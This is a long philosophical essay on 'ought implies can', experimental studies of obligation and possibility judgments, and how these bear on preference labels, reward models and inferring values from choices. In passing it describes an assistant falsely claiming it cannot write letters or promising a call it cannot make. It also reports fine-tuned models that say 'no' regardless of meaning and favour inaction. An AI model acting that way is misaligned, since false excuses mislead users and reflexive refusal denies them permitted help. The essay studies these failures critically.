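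Both sides assume that he *can* write the review, so "ought implies can" does not release him from any obligation. They disagree about whether he should treat his own future failure as a fixed fact when he answers the letter. An adviser could reasonably tell him to decline without saying that he is unable to write the review, or that there would be nothing wrong with failing to write it.

David Estlund applies the point to politics in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He argues that people's unwillingness to do something doesn't limit what justice requires, even when that unwillingness is widespread and permanent. A theory of justice therefore isn't wrong just because it requires people to be less selfish than they will ever be. Estlund also denies that people are exempt from a requirement merely because they can't bring themselves to meet it.

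Some cases lie between the two. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes what Bernard Williams called moral incapacity, in which someone sees that an act is possible but cannot bring themselves to do it, and on reflection endorses being that way. The friend who "can't" betray the widow's secret is probably like this. His incapacity expresses his values, so it would be odd to say that it frees him from a duty. A phobia is different because someone who has one may wish to be rid of it. A chatbot trained to decline requests for threatening letters will do so predictably, but a reliable refusal is not an inability in the sense the principle uses.

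### What people say about duties nobody can fulfil

Most defenders of the principle think it is true because of what "ought" and "can" mean, which is why Henne and colleagues believe surveys are relevant to it. Competent speakers who know that Pat isn't male won't call Pat a bachelor. If the meaning of "ought" included "can" the way the meaning of "bachelor" includes "male", competent speakers who know that an agent can't do something should deny that the agent ought to do it.

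Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested this in eight experiments with American adults recruited online, about 40 for each version of a story. Participants read a few sentences about someone who cannot do something helpful. They then picked one of four statements, which combined having or lacking a duty with being able or unable to fulfil it. Random choice would give each statement 25% of the responses.

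| Experiment | Story | Participants | Chose "has the duty but is unable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walter promises a lift from the airport, then has a car accident or depression | 80 | 80% (accident), 88% (depression) |
| 2 | A playground worker can't pick up broken glass because of paralysis or a panic attack | 160 | 88–98% |
| 3 | The airport story, about Walter or about "you" | 164 | 76% (Walter), 89% ("you") |
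| 4 | A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 41 | 93% |
| 5 | A bystander can't save a drowning girl; his paralysis is sudden or dates from birth | 81 | 88% (sudden), 95% (from birth) |
| 6 | The girl is too far away for this man, or for any human being, to reach in time | 81 | 90% (this man), 95% (anyone) |
| 7 | The bystander is able or unable to save her; the question is about moral or legal duty | 160 | 78% (moral duty, unable) |
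| 8 | Walter's accident again, with a question about duty or about blame | 79 | 85% (duty) |

People judged blame quite differently from obligation. In the last experiment, 97% of those who answered the question about blame said that Walter was unable to collect his passenger and was not to blame. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that people ordinarily reject "ought implies can" and may accept "blame implies can".

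Some of these results are less telling than they look. The lifeguard can save either swimmer, though not both. Participants who gave her a duty to rescue both may have meant that she had a duty to each, and she could have fulfilled either one. In the first experiment, everyone agreed that the accident made Walter "literally unable" to drive to the airport, but only 32% said this of his depression. Most of that group had apparently put him closer to "will not" than to "cannot", and they also blamed him more. (Of the 13 who did accept that he was literally unable, 92% still gave him the duty.)

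Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, reached a different view of what drives these judgments. In their first experiment, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read both versions and rated, from −50 to 50, how far they agreed that Adams still ought, at 11:45, to keep the noon appointment. Sixty-eight percent disagreed when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose, even though he could not arrive by noon in either version.

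The second experiment, with 195 participants, used only a breakdown scenario. Ratings of "ought" correlated with ratings of blame but not with ratings of ability. Among those who accepted that Adams could not keep his promise, the correlation was 0.24 for blame and 0.07 for ability, and the latter was indistinguishable from zero. The third experiment compared promises with plans a person had made only for his own enjoyment, and blame affected "ought" ratings only for the promises. Henne and colleagues infer that philosophers accept "ought implies can" because they conflate "ought" with blame.

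The missing correlation is weak evidence, however, because every participant in the second experiment read about the same breakdown. Among those who understood the story, the "can" ratings differed only in how firmly people denied that Adams could make it, which left very little variation for the "ought" ratings to correlate with. Kurthy and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the third experiment. Among participants who accepted the inability, "ought" correlated with "can" at 0.32 and with blame at 0.40, which suggests that both matter.

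Kurthy and colleagues' own six studies found the opposite. They suspected that participants chose "obligated, but not able" because it best summarized the airport story, in which a promise comes before an accident. In their first study, 123 people read about Walter's accident and saw one of three sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% answered that Walter was obligated. When the inability came first in the sentence ("not able, but obligated"), 47.5% did. When the answers read "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", 5% did.

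Next they gave the original question to 43 people and asked what the answer meant. Of the 31 who had chosen "obligated, but not able", 23 said they did *not* mean that Walter was still obligated after the accident. In four further studies, they confirmed that participants understood the agent's inability and then asked whether the agent was "still" obligated "under these circumstances". In the airport story, 126 of 127 people said no, as did 86% in the playground story, 79% in the lifeguard story and 73% in the story of the drowning girl. Several of the others explained that the agent should *try*, or do something else, such as warn the children about the glass. An agent may be able to do those things, so these answers are compatible with the principle.

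The phrase "because he is unable" might seem to suggest an argument to participants. Kurthy and colleagues checked this by dropping it from the playground story, and 84% still denied the duty. But they still asked about the inability first and kept the phrase "under these circumstances", both of which suggest the same argument. They also retested only the sudden paralysis, not the paralysis from birth. A man who has never been able to walk could not have saved the girl at any earlier time, so the order of events can't explain why 95% of participants said he had the duty.

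Turri tried to settle the question of timing by having people draw bars on a timeline to show how long various statements stayed true. In one of his experiments, with 118 participants, Alex has promised to deliver a document by 4 pm. In one version, he must drive it there and has to leave by 3. On average, participants judged that Alex could deliver on time until about 3:16, that there was a point in encouraging him until about 3:17, and that he was responsible until about 4:09. In a version where he could email the document up to the last minute, all three ended at around 4.

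This is the best evidence that people think a duty can outlast the ability to fulfil it and ends near the deadline, as a careful opponent of the principle would hold. It isn't decisive, since the statement was that Alex has a responsibility "to deliver the document by 4 pm", and some people may have drawn the bar to 4 because that time appears in the statement.

Later studies of the culpable cases mostly favour the principle. Cohen describes one by Michael Hannon that repeated the question about Adams staying at home. This time 70% agreed that he still ought to meet Brown at noon. Hannon then offered them a choice of interpretations, and 58% of those who agreed chose the reading that Adams ought *to have* met Brown and should have left earlier. So at most 29% of all participants could have meant that he was obliged to do the impossible.

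For his doctoral dissertation, Kyle Thompson (2019) had participants think aloud as they answered questions from Chituc and colleagues' third experiment, and interviewed them afterwards. In the main story, Brown has promised to meet Adams at a cinema at six and deliberately waits at home until he can't arrive in time. The ratings were similar to those in the original experiment, indicating that Brown can't make it, is to blame, and ought to make it. But participants' explanations did not match their ratings. They said that Brown ought to *try*, or that he *should have* left by 5:45. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods*, reports that almost 90% accepted the principle that "ought" implies "can". Thompson, in *Intentional Inaction, Blame, and Obligation*, adds that some people's comments were the opposite of what their ratings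 suggested.

In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Turri objects that an interview may lead people to switch from describing a duty to encouraging or blaming, so their second answer is no truer than their first. He also points to Buckwalter and Turri's seventh experiment, in which changing "morally obligated" to "legally obligated" made most people deny that the paralysed man had a duty. He takes this to suggest that people can easily deny an impossible duty when they want to. The comparison is weaker evidence than he thinks, because 61% also denied that an *able* bystander had a legal duty to save the girl. Most of them evidently thought the law requires no rescue at all.

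The largest study is the least informative about ability. In *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked 1,070 people about someone who stays seated on a full train when a passenger on crutches gets on. In one group, the seated person was described as asleep, which was meant to make them unable to give up the seat. But the typical participant in that group still "somewhat agreed" that the sleeper *could* give it up, and no participant rated both "can" and "ought". The study does show a framing effect, since participants were more likely to say the sleeper ought to give up the seat if the sleeper was "you" than if it was "Alex".

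Nobody has shown that ordinary people reject the principle, or that it is part of what "ought" means. Cohen notes that Vranas and other defenders never expected conceptual truths to be obvious to everyone. That is fair, but it also means that favourable surveys can't do much to support their view. The teams agree that inability sharply reduces blame when it isn't the agent's fault, and Turri's results suggest that it also removes the point of urging someone to act. Whether people say that a duty remains depends heavily on how the question is worded. Nearly all the participants were English-speaking Americans. Buckwalter mentions one comparison with German speakers, who also sometimes attributed impossible duties but were slower to blame.

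### What a reward model should inherit

None of these experiments involved a reward model. All of them concerned duties to *do* something, and no team asked whether an impossible act would have been wrong. The experiments can still help decide which judgments about the widow should change when a phone becomes unavailable.

| Judgment | If there is no phone |
|---|---|
| The assistant should make the condolence call now | Withdraw it |
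| The assistant deserves a lower score because no call took place | Withdraw it, unless the assistant caused the problem |
| The assistant should say that it can't call, and offer what it can do | Add it |
| A promise to call still binds until its deadline | Disputed |
| The condolence call would be kind | Keep it |
| The threatening call would be wrong | Keep it |

The disputed row matters less than one might expect. Suppose an assistant with no phone tells the user, "I'll ring her at six." Philosophers could argue about whether, at half past five, it still ought to make the call. Either way, the earlier reply should be scored down because it promised something the assistant could not do. At six, the assistant's best response is to admit that it did not call and help the user to do so.

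A reward model should be stricter with a policy that will not do something than with one that cannot. A policy that has the user's draft in front of it and keeps failing to correct the widow's name is like Procrastinate, who can do the job but tends not to. If the reward model excused the errors a policy tends to make, training would not correct them. Harmful output should score low even if the current policy could hardly have produced anything else. The surgeon's compulsion may free him from blame, but a reward is meant to change what the policy does next, and it can do that without assigning blame.

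Developers who ask raters "Should the assistant have called her?" will get a mix of answers about duty, blame and whether there was any point in trying. In the airport story, changing the wording cut the share of people who affirmed the duty from 88% to 5%, although the facts stayed the same. Asking "Could it have called?" and "Would the call have been wrong?" separately at least prevents an answer about the phone from being mistaken for an answer about the threat.

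## How the options considered affect moral judgments

Asking people separately whether an act is possible and whether it is right helps only if they can answer the two questions separately, and people who judge quickly often can't. What they think is right affects what they say is possible, and vice versa. Their verdict on an act can also change with the alternatives they have in mind. This change is sometimes justified, because what else a person could have done often matters morally.

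### Which options come to mind

Suppose a woman's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Phillips and Knobe (2018), in *The psychological representation of modality*, point out that she could in principle think of hailing a taxi, calling a friend, stealing a car, persuading the airport to delay the flight, or levitating. They argue that people in her position tend to think only of options like hailing a taxi or calling a friend. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Limiting the options this way makes sense because the full list is endless and most options are useless.

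*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports three studies of whether this default affects what people say is possible. The first used 144 events in short stories about people with a problem. In an example from Phillips (2017), Josh's car has broken down and he has a flight to catch. He might hail a taxi (ordinary), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport to the airport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transport (immoral) or trade his car for a lift (irrational). Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to say whether each event was possible, while the others had time to think.

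Time pressure had little effect on answers about the taxi but a large effect on answers about the immoral acts. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that participants called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible on reflection and as many as half when they had to hurry. In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (2017), Phillips gives a figure of almost 40% for hurried answers about immoral and irrational acts, and says that people who reflected rarely called them impossible. Pooling the two kinds of act may explain the lower hurried figure, because the effect was weaker for irrational acts, but a quarter still seems too many to count as "rarely". The reflective figure matters for reward models because people take longer than a second and a half to compare two chatbot replies.

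The second study replaced "possible" with other words, asking what the person in the story could, might, may or ought to do. These questions have different meanings, but under time pressure the answers converged. Inside Science's *Humans Need Time to Realize They Can Do Bad Things* (2017) reports that people accepted some acts and rejected others whichever question they were asked, treating acts that were wrong as if they were impossible.

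The third study looked at judgments that depend on a person's alternatives. Whether Josh was forced to sneak onto a bus, for instance, depends on what else he could have done. Phillips and Cushman found that such judgments follow people's quick judgments of what is possible rather than their considered ones, so the quick answers seem to be more than mistakes. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, had already proposed that morality affects judgments about freedom and causation by changing which alternatives seem relevant.

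Participants may not have misjudged what Josh was able to do. Under time pressure, they may have understood "Is it possible?" as "Is it a possible solution?", and stealing a car is a poor solution. Cushman comes close to this reading when he tells the Harvard Gazette that ordinary people want to be practical about the world, not perfectly accurate. If so, the studies show that people in a hurry answer a different question from the one they were asked, which would spoil a dataset as much as errors about feasibility would.

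In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the experiment as a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. They found the effect again, and it varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected a wartime setting, where killing combatants is permissible, to change what people treated as possible, but it didn't do so in the way they predicted. FORRT's *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication. A later study of moral judgment, described below, also found the effect.

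### Children, and the word "possible"

Young children make the same mistake without time pressure. In *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, Shtulman and Phillips (2018) told 80 children aged 3 to 10, and 101 adults, eight stories, each with five endings. In one story, Melissa doesn't want to go to school because she will miss her mother. She might agree to do something special with her mother afterwards, snap her fingers and make it Saturday, get her mother to sit through all her classes, go to school in pyjamas, or lie that the school is closed. Participants said whether each ending could happen in real life or whether it would be okay.

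Preschoolers mixed up the two questions in both directions. They tended to judge that physically abnormal events, such as floating in the air, were wrong, and that lying to a parent was impossible. In a second study, with 74 children and 78 adults, Shtulman and Phillips asked instead whether an event would need magic and whether it should lead to punishment, and found the same pattern. This weakens the objection about wording, at least for children, who might take "could" to mean "is allowed to" but are unlikely to take "would need magic" that way.

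*Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* also found that children gave similar answers when asked what could happen, what has happened and whether a statement might be true, although they were somewhat more willing to say that a person *could* have a pet peacock than that anyone ever had. Shtulman and Phillips conclude that children have to learn the difference between "could" and "should". Adults have evidently learned this difference but need a moment to apply it.

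### When the impossible seems wrong

The studies of Josh and his car concern possible acts that people call impossible because they are immoral. The report's first confusion runs the other way, from impossible to forbidden. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* looked for it in adults. In one of its 12 stories, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class and discovers that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. The participants judged 20 things she might do, including:

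- serve ice cream instead (ordinary);
- discover a nut-free cake in the house (improbable);
- postpone the party for a month (irrational);
- lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral);
- zap the nuts from the cake (impossible).

The 584 participants each answered one of five moral questions about all 240 actions. The questions were whether the action was morally acceptable, whether it was okay, whether it would meet with approval, whether people should allow it, and whether the person in the story should do it. Some participants had about a second and a half for each action, and the rest had as long as they liked. Another 192 people judged whether the same actions were possible.

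Hurrying made people more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions were *not permissible*, but had no detectable effect on their judgments of immoral actions. Zapping the nuts out of a cake wouldn't be wrong if someone could do it, so this looks like the first confusion. However, the result is an average over five questions, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. This matters because "no" is a reasonable answer to one of them, whether Emily should do something impossible, but not to whether doing it would be okay.

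For all five questions, quick moral answers correlated more strongly with quick possibility answers (0.68 to 0.80) than slow moral answers did (0.53 to 0.71). Participants also distinguished less between the moral questions under time pressure. Across the immoral actions, the average correlation between one moral question and another was 0.23 when people reflected and 0.83 when they hurried. Random clicking can't explain this, because it would have made the correlations smaller. A general tendency to say no can't explain it either, since hurried participants were more likely to call physically impossible events possible.

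The study is less conclusive about acts like phoning without a phone. Within each kind of action, quick moral answers correlated with quick possibility answers in 21 of 25 comparisons, and the four exceptions all involved physically impossible actions. Perhaps answers about actions like zapping nuts out of a cake vary too little to show a correlation, because nearly everyone agrees they are impossible. The paper also assumes that "should" implies "can", although Buckwalter and Turri found that people assigned duties to agents who couldn't fulfil them.

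Other evidence suggests that people who are not in a hurry can keep the two judgments apart. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* gave about 320 people dilemmas about sacrificing someone for the greater good. The sacrifice was a plausible way to bring about the good result in some versions but not in others. Plausibility made people more willing to choose the sacrifice but did not reliably change their moral judgment of it, which is how feasibility ought to work. However, Shtulman and Phillips describe an earlier study by Shtulman and Tong in which college-educated adults who thought more extraordinary events were possible, such as bringing back an extinct species, also thought more extraordinary actions were permissible. The relationship held after controlling for how easily people felt disgust. It may reflect general open-mindedness rather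 than confusion between the two questions.

### Do annotators do this?

Hurried annotators might carry these habits into preference labels. This is only a hypothesis, because the participants in these experiments judged single acts and did not compare chatbot replies. If it is right, an annotator who feels that a condolence call is not an option because the assistant has no phone may overrate a reply that calls the idea inappropriate. An annotator who feels that a threatening letter is not an option because it is cruel may accept the false excuse that the assistant cannot write letters. These two labels would push the reward model towards opposite mistakes.

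The effect may not be large. Annotators have to read two replies, which takes far longer than the deadline in the experiments, and a tired annotator may simply pick the longer one. The evidence on time pressure and moral judgment is also mixed. *Dual processes and moral conflict* notes that limiting people's time sometimes makes them less willing to endorse harm for the greater good, but other attempts to show this failed. A direct test would give annotators random time limits and the same replies to the four requests about the widow, with and without a phone. If hurry causes the confusion, the difference between the kind call and the cruel one should shrink as the limit gets shorter.

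Asking annotators to imagine that the assistant had a phone might help, but the imagined change needs to be small. According to *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine alternatives, the moral imagination can immediately change judgments and even neutralise a completely unacceptable action. An annotator who imagines the phone and also imagines that the widow is a blackmailer is no longer judging the original threat.

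### When another option should change the verdict

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a case in which the correct verdict on an act depends on what else was feasible. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can save both of them or just one, but either way the building will crush your arms. Most people find the following verdicts plausible.

| Act | If you can reach only one child | If you can reach both |
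|---|---|---|
| Save neither | Permissible | Permissible |
| Save one | Permissible, and heroic | Wrong |
| Save both | Not an option | Permissible, and heroic |

Saving one child is wrong only in the right-hand column, where it means leaving the other to die for nothing. Horton's problem is that these verdicts seem to lead somewhere absurd:

1. It is permissible to save neither child, because the sacrifice is so great.
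2. It is wrong to save only one when you could save both at no extra cost.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the first rather than the second.
4. So, if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save neither rather than one.

It seems wrong to tell someone who is willing to lose both arms to save one child that it would be better to walk away. Horton avoids this conclusion by arguing that saving neither child is permissible only for people who are unwilling to make the sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice excuses them, but people who are willing to make it for one child no longer have that excuse for failing to save both.

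The table's judgments also can't be reproduced by a system that gives each act a fixed moral score and calls an act permissible if no available act scores higher. In the left-hand column, saving neither and saving one are both permissible, so they must have equal scores. In the right-hand column, saving neither is still permissible, so no available act scores higher than it or than saving one. Saving one should therefore be permissible too, but it isn't. The economist Amartya Sen called the consistency condition that fails here "property β".

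A reward model can avoid this difficulty because it scores a response together with its prompt, and the prompt can say who is within reach. If the prompt leaves that out, the same label will be right for one situation and wrong for the other. Anyone who tries to infer a rescuer's values from the choice without knowing who was within reach will go wrong for the same reason. The same point applies to smaller matters. If an assistant with an email account sends condolences to a widow but not to her son, when a single message could have gone to both, it has slighted the son. If it had no address for him and no way to find one, it did nothing wrong, though it should tell the user that it couldn't reach him.

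Training a reward model to ignore feasibility can't protect it from confusion. A judge needs a reason why the extra option affects the verdict. In Horton's case, the reason is easy to give. When the rescuer can reach both children, saving only one lets the other die even though saving both would require no further sacrifice.

### When it should not

Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) contains a case where such a reason is hard to find. An empty trolley is rolling towards six trapped people. Far up the track is a very heavy man on roller skates, and you can stop the trolley by remotely starting the skates and sending him into its path, which will kill him. When the only alternative is to let the six die, people usually say you may not do this. Unger adds two more options. You could divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill three people, or send another trolley into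 it, killing the two people on board. Given all four options, people tend to accept sacrificing the skater, since only one person dies.

The skater's death harms him just as much when there are more options. If anything, the new options should make his death harder to justify, since diverting the trolley would now save the six without using anybody's body as a brake. Unger thinks the verdict with four options is more trustworthy because the longer list frees people from a distorting habit of thought. Others would trust the first verdict. But the two verdicts can't both be right unless the extra options matter morally, and it is hard to see how they do.

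In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020), Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer tested whether adding irrelevant options to trolley cases changes how people judge the original act. It did, including among professional philosophers, so replacing ordinary annotators with trained ethicists is unlikely to remove the effect.

An option can affect people's choices even when nobody can take it. Psychologists call an option that people can see but not choose a *phantom*, a term from Anthony Pratkanis and Peter Farquhar's work in the early 1990s. Suppose a user is choosing between two couriers for a letter to the widow, one cheap and slow, the other expensive and fast. The website also lists a third courier that is slightly cheaper and faster than the expensive one, but fully booked. In experiments like this, the unavailable option tends to draw people towards the available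 option that is most similar but slightly worse, which here is the expensive courier. These experiments have mostly concerned purchases and similar choices, so applying their results to moral judgment is an extrapolation.

A phantom, meaning an unavailable option, can still be relevant. For example, learning that a faster courier exists may tell the user that the expensive one is overpriced. But a phantom shouldn't change the judgment when it provides no such information. Preference pairs about missing tools often contain possible phantoms, because when a user asks for a call the assistant can't make, the judge reads about the call before either reply mentions it.

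### Language models and lists of options

Language models show several of these effects, which matters because developers use them both as assistants and as judges. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compares a range of models with people in four studies. In the first, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set a moral rule against the greater good, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. They thus showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action.

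The second study, with 474 people, varied the wording. Unlike the human participants, most of the models tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant. Such a model might say no when asked whether to tell the widow about her husband's debts, and also say no when asked in a separate conversation whether to keep them from her. It would then be recommending silence in the first conversation and disclosure in the second, even though the two options were the same in both. A third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts and 491 human participants, found both biases again.

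The fourth study compared models before and after developers fine-tuned them as chatbots, and the biases probably came from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the stage that uses preference labels, so the reward model may have contributed to the biases. But fine-tuning usually also includes training on written examples, so the comparison can't show whether the reward model was responsible. A bias towards "no" could also look like good moral judgment in a test made up of harmful requests, where "no" is usually correct.

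The order of the options can also change a model's verdict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, gave a small language model 680 morally ambiguous scenarios, each with two options. Swapping the order of the options changed the verdict in 14.3% of cases. They then trained the model to argue about dilemmas, using its own judgments of which arguments were better, and the figure fell to 6.6%.

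The training dilemmas came from classic novels, and each went through an unusually careful feasibility check. A larger model translated the dilemma into logical formulas, and a program then checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Without such a check, a model can escape a dilemma by proposing a compromise that the story leaves open. The program checks only the formulas, so it would miss errors in the translation.

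Training made the model more consistent but did not improve its judgment. It accepted a user's slanted framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also became less stable as a judge of arguments, failing to pick the same winner in both orders for 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5%. A much larger model failed on 10.7%. A developer who uses a small AI judge and shows it each pair in only one order will therefore collect many labels that depend on the order.

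Researchers also influence the answer by deciding which replies to allow. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Paul Röttger, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models a well-known political questionnaire that includes moral propositions. The models gave substantively different answers when they had to pick a listed option than when they could reply in their own words. A forced choice between "permissible" and "forbidden" excludes "it can't be done, but it would be wrong", which is the right answer about the threatening call.

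Adding an explicit option to abstain can make models abstain more often without making them more careful about their chances of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of small open models answering factual questions. The prompts told the models to answer only if they were sufficiently likely to be right, with a threshold of 75%. On average they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added one line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but it changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also cites work by Ling and colleagues in which an added "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions.

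These were questions of fact, but a similar problem could arise if developers try to fix the forced choice by adding "not feasible" to the list. A model might choose that option just because it is available. Developers should therefore also test the model on many feasible acts, to check whether it chooses "not feasible" only when something prevents the act. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy can change with the template used to present the question.

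Decoys also affect language models. Itay Itzhak, Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that adding an option inferior to one of the others could shift a model's choice towards the better of the two, and that models trained to follow instructions showed such biases more strongly. Those models were choosing between options, not grading replies. An AI judge that sees only two replies at a time has no third reply to influence its judgment, but one that ranks four or five together does. Developers often split such rankings into pairs for training, so a weak reply could affect the label on two others without leaving any trace in the resulting pair.

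Marking an option as unavailable would be the most direct test of whether a judge, human or artificial, uses feasibility properly. Horton's case can have three versions: one child in the building, two children within reach, and two children with the second sealed off behind a wall. Saving one child is permissible in the first version, wrong in the second and permissible in the third. A judge that still condemns the rescuer in the third version is accounting for the second child but not the wall. A judge that approves in all three may be ignoring the second child, or may think that anyone who gives up both arms has done enough. We would need its reasons to tell which.

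## Inferring values from choices when the available options are unknown

Someone who didn't know that a wall kept the rescuer from reaching the second child might conclude that the rescuer cared little about that child. That would be unfair, because not choosing an option shows that a person values it less only if the person could have chosen it. Programs that learn people's values from their choices can make the same mistake. Researchers have studied this mistake mostly with simulated robots, so its importance for chatbots is partly inferred.

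### What one choice shows

Most of this research assumes that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes don't. If C is the option set and r(c) is the value of option c to the person, the probability of choosing c is

P(c | C) = exp(r(c)) / sum over C of exp(r(c')),

where c' stands for each option in turn. Many versions multiply every value by a number that measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Here that number is 1. With only two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

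Suppose a woman learns that a distant cousin is in need. She values giving money at 2 and ignoring the need at 0, so she gives money. She couldn't help in person because she had no way to get there. A learner that doesn't know this assumes she had all three options. It considers it equally likely that she values helping in person at 3 or at −3.

1. If the value is 3, the probability that she gives money is e²/(e² + e⁰ + e³), or about 0.26.
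2. If the value is −3, the probability is e²/(e² + e⁰ + e⁻³), or about 0.88.
3. The hypotheses started out equally likely, so the probability of the low value is now 0.88/(0.88 + 0.26), or about 0.77.

After three such gifts, the probability of the low value is about 0.97, and the mistaken learner is nearly certain that she dislikes helping in person. More gifts make this learner more confident but no more accurate. With the correct option set, a gift of money has a probability of e²/(e² + e⁰), or 0.88, under both hypotheses. The probability of the low value then stays at 0.5 however often she gives, so the learner finds out nothing about her attitude to helping in person. It shouldn't treat the absence of in-person help as a sign of approval either.

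These numbers also depend on the formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning to act well. For one broad class of them, behaviour in general reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. The noisy-choice assumption allows a reward learner to infer more.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many kinds of human feedback fit the formula. To use it, a researcher has to specify the option set and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to what the robot would then do. If someone switches a robot off, for example, the options are switching it off, which maps to the robot staying where it is, and leaving it alone, which maps to the robot carrying on.

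Feedback can also be unintentional. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot finds a spotless carpet, infers that people have avoided walking on it, and avoids it too. But if the room had been locked since the carpet was laid, its condition would not be evidence of what people want. They call an unstated option set "risky" because nobody observes it directly and the robot may get it wrong.

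### Which errors do most harm

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) investigate what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

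They classify errors by how the learner's option set differs from the person's, and by whether the person's set includes the best option from the two sets combined. The table gives the average regret for each class, meaning the reward the learner lost by using the wrong option set instead of the right one.

| Class | Learner's option set | Does the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
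| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a learner that only leaves options out can't add a best option that the person lacks. Freedman and colleagues also exclude cases in which the person chooses something outside the learner's set, because the learner could then detect its mistake and fall back on a safe default.

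The woman's gift belongs to class B2 if helping in person has a value of 3, and to A2 if it has a value of −3. In the A2 case, the learner's conclusion is true only by luck. Cases like this can make regret negative, because the wrong option set leads the learner towards the right answer.

The experiments used four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her. The learner inferred how she weighed lava and time, and planned its own route accordingly. There were 24 runs for each class.

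Median regret was zero in every class, so the errors often had no effect on how well the learner did. Class B3 had by far the highest mean regret, but its worst run, with a regret of 24.7, accounted for about half the total across all 24 runs. B3 errors can therefore be disastrous, but the experiment doesn't show that they usually are.

Leaving out real options (class A1) made the learner overconfident, and adding unavailable ones (class A2) made it underconfident by the same average amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. This result would be of little help to someone whose robot had made an A1 error.

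The option sets in these runs were random, but in a fifth grid Freedman and colleagues used a more realistic error. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as a stopping place. She therefore missed a route that avoided the lava and demonstrated a long one that went through it. The learner treated the safe route as one she had considered and rejected, and had a regret of 0.67.

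In class B3, the learner can infer the opposite of the truth when the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set. In one example, the person has two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes in the learner's set are shorter and have less lava, so the learner infers that she likes both lava and long walks.

The same thing can happen with the gift. Suppose ignoring the need counts as 0 units of help, giving money as 1 and helping in person as 2. The learner has to infer whether the woman values each unit at +1 or −1, and starts by treating both as equally likely. She values it at +1. She can only give money or ignore the need, and she gives money.

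| Learner's option set | Probability that she values helping |
|---|---|
| Ignore, give money (correct) | 0.73 |
| Ignore, give money, help in person (B2) | 0.50 |
| Give money, help in person (B3) | 0.27 |

In the bottom row, her gift is evidence against her kindness because the learner thinks it was the least she could do.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large option set, which makes B3 errors less likely. In the table, adding "ignore" to the bottom row's set leads to no conclusion instead of a false one. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) gives the opposite advice. In its analysis and experiments, underestimating what a person could have done led to safer learning. The first calculation supports this, since a learner that leaves out helping in person stays at 0.5.

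The two pieces of advice conflict less if we ask which options to include. Leaving out an act the person may have been unable to do loses little, but leaving out something she could easily have done, such as doing nothing, can reverse the conclusion. *I Know What You Meant* generates alternatives that are similar to or simpler than what the person did, and ignoring the need is simpler than giving money.

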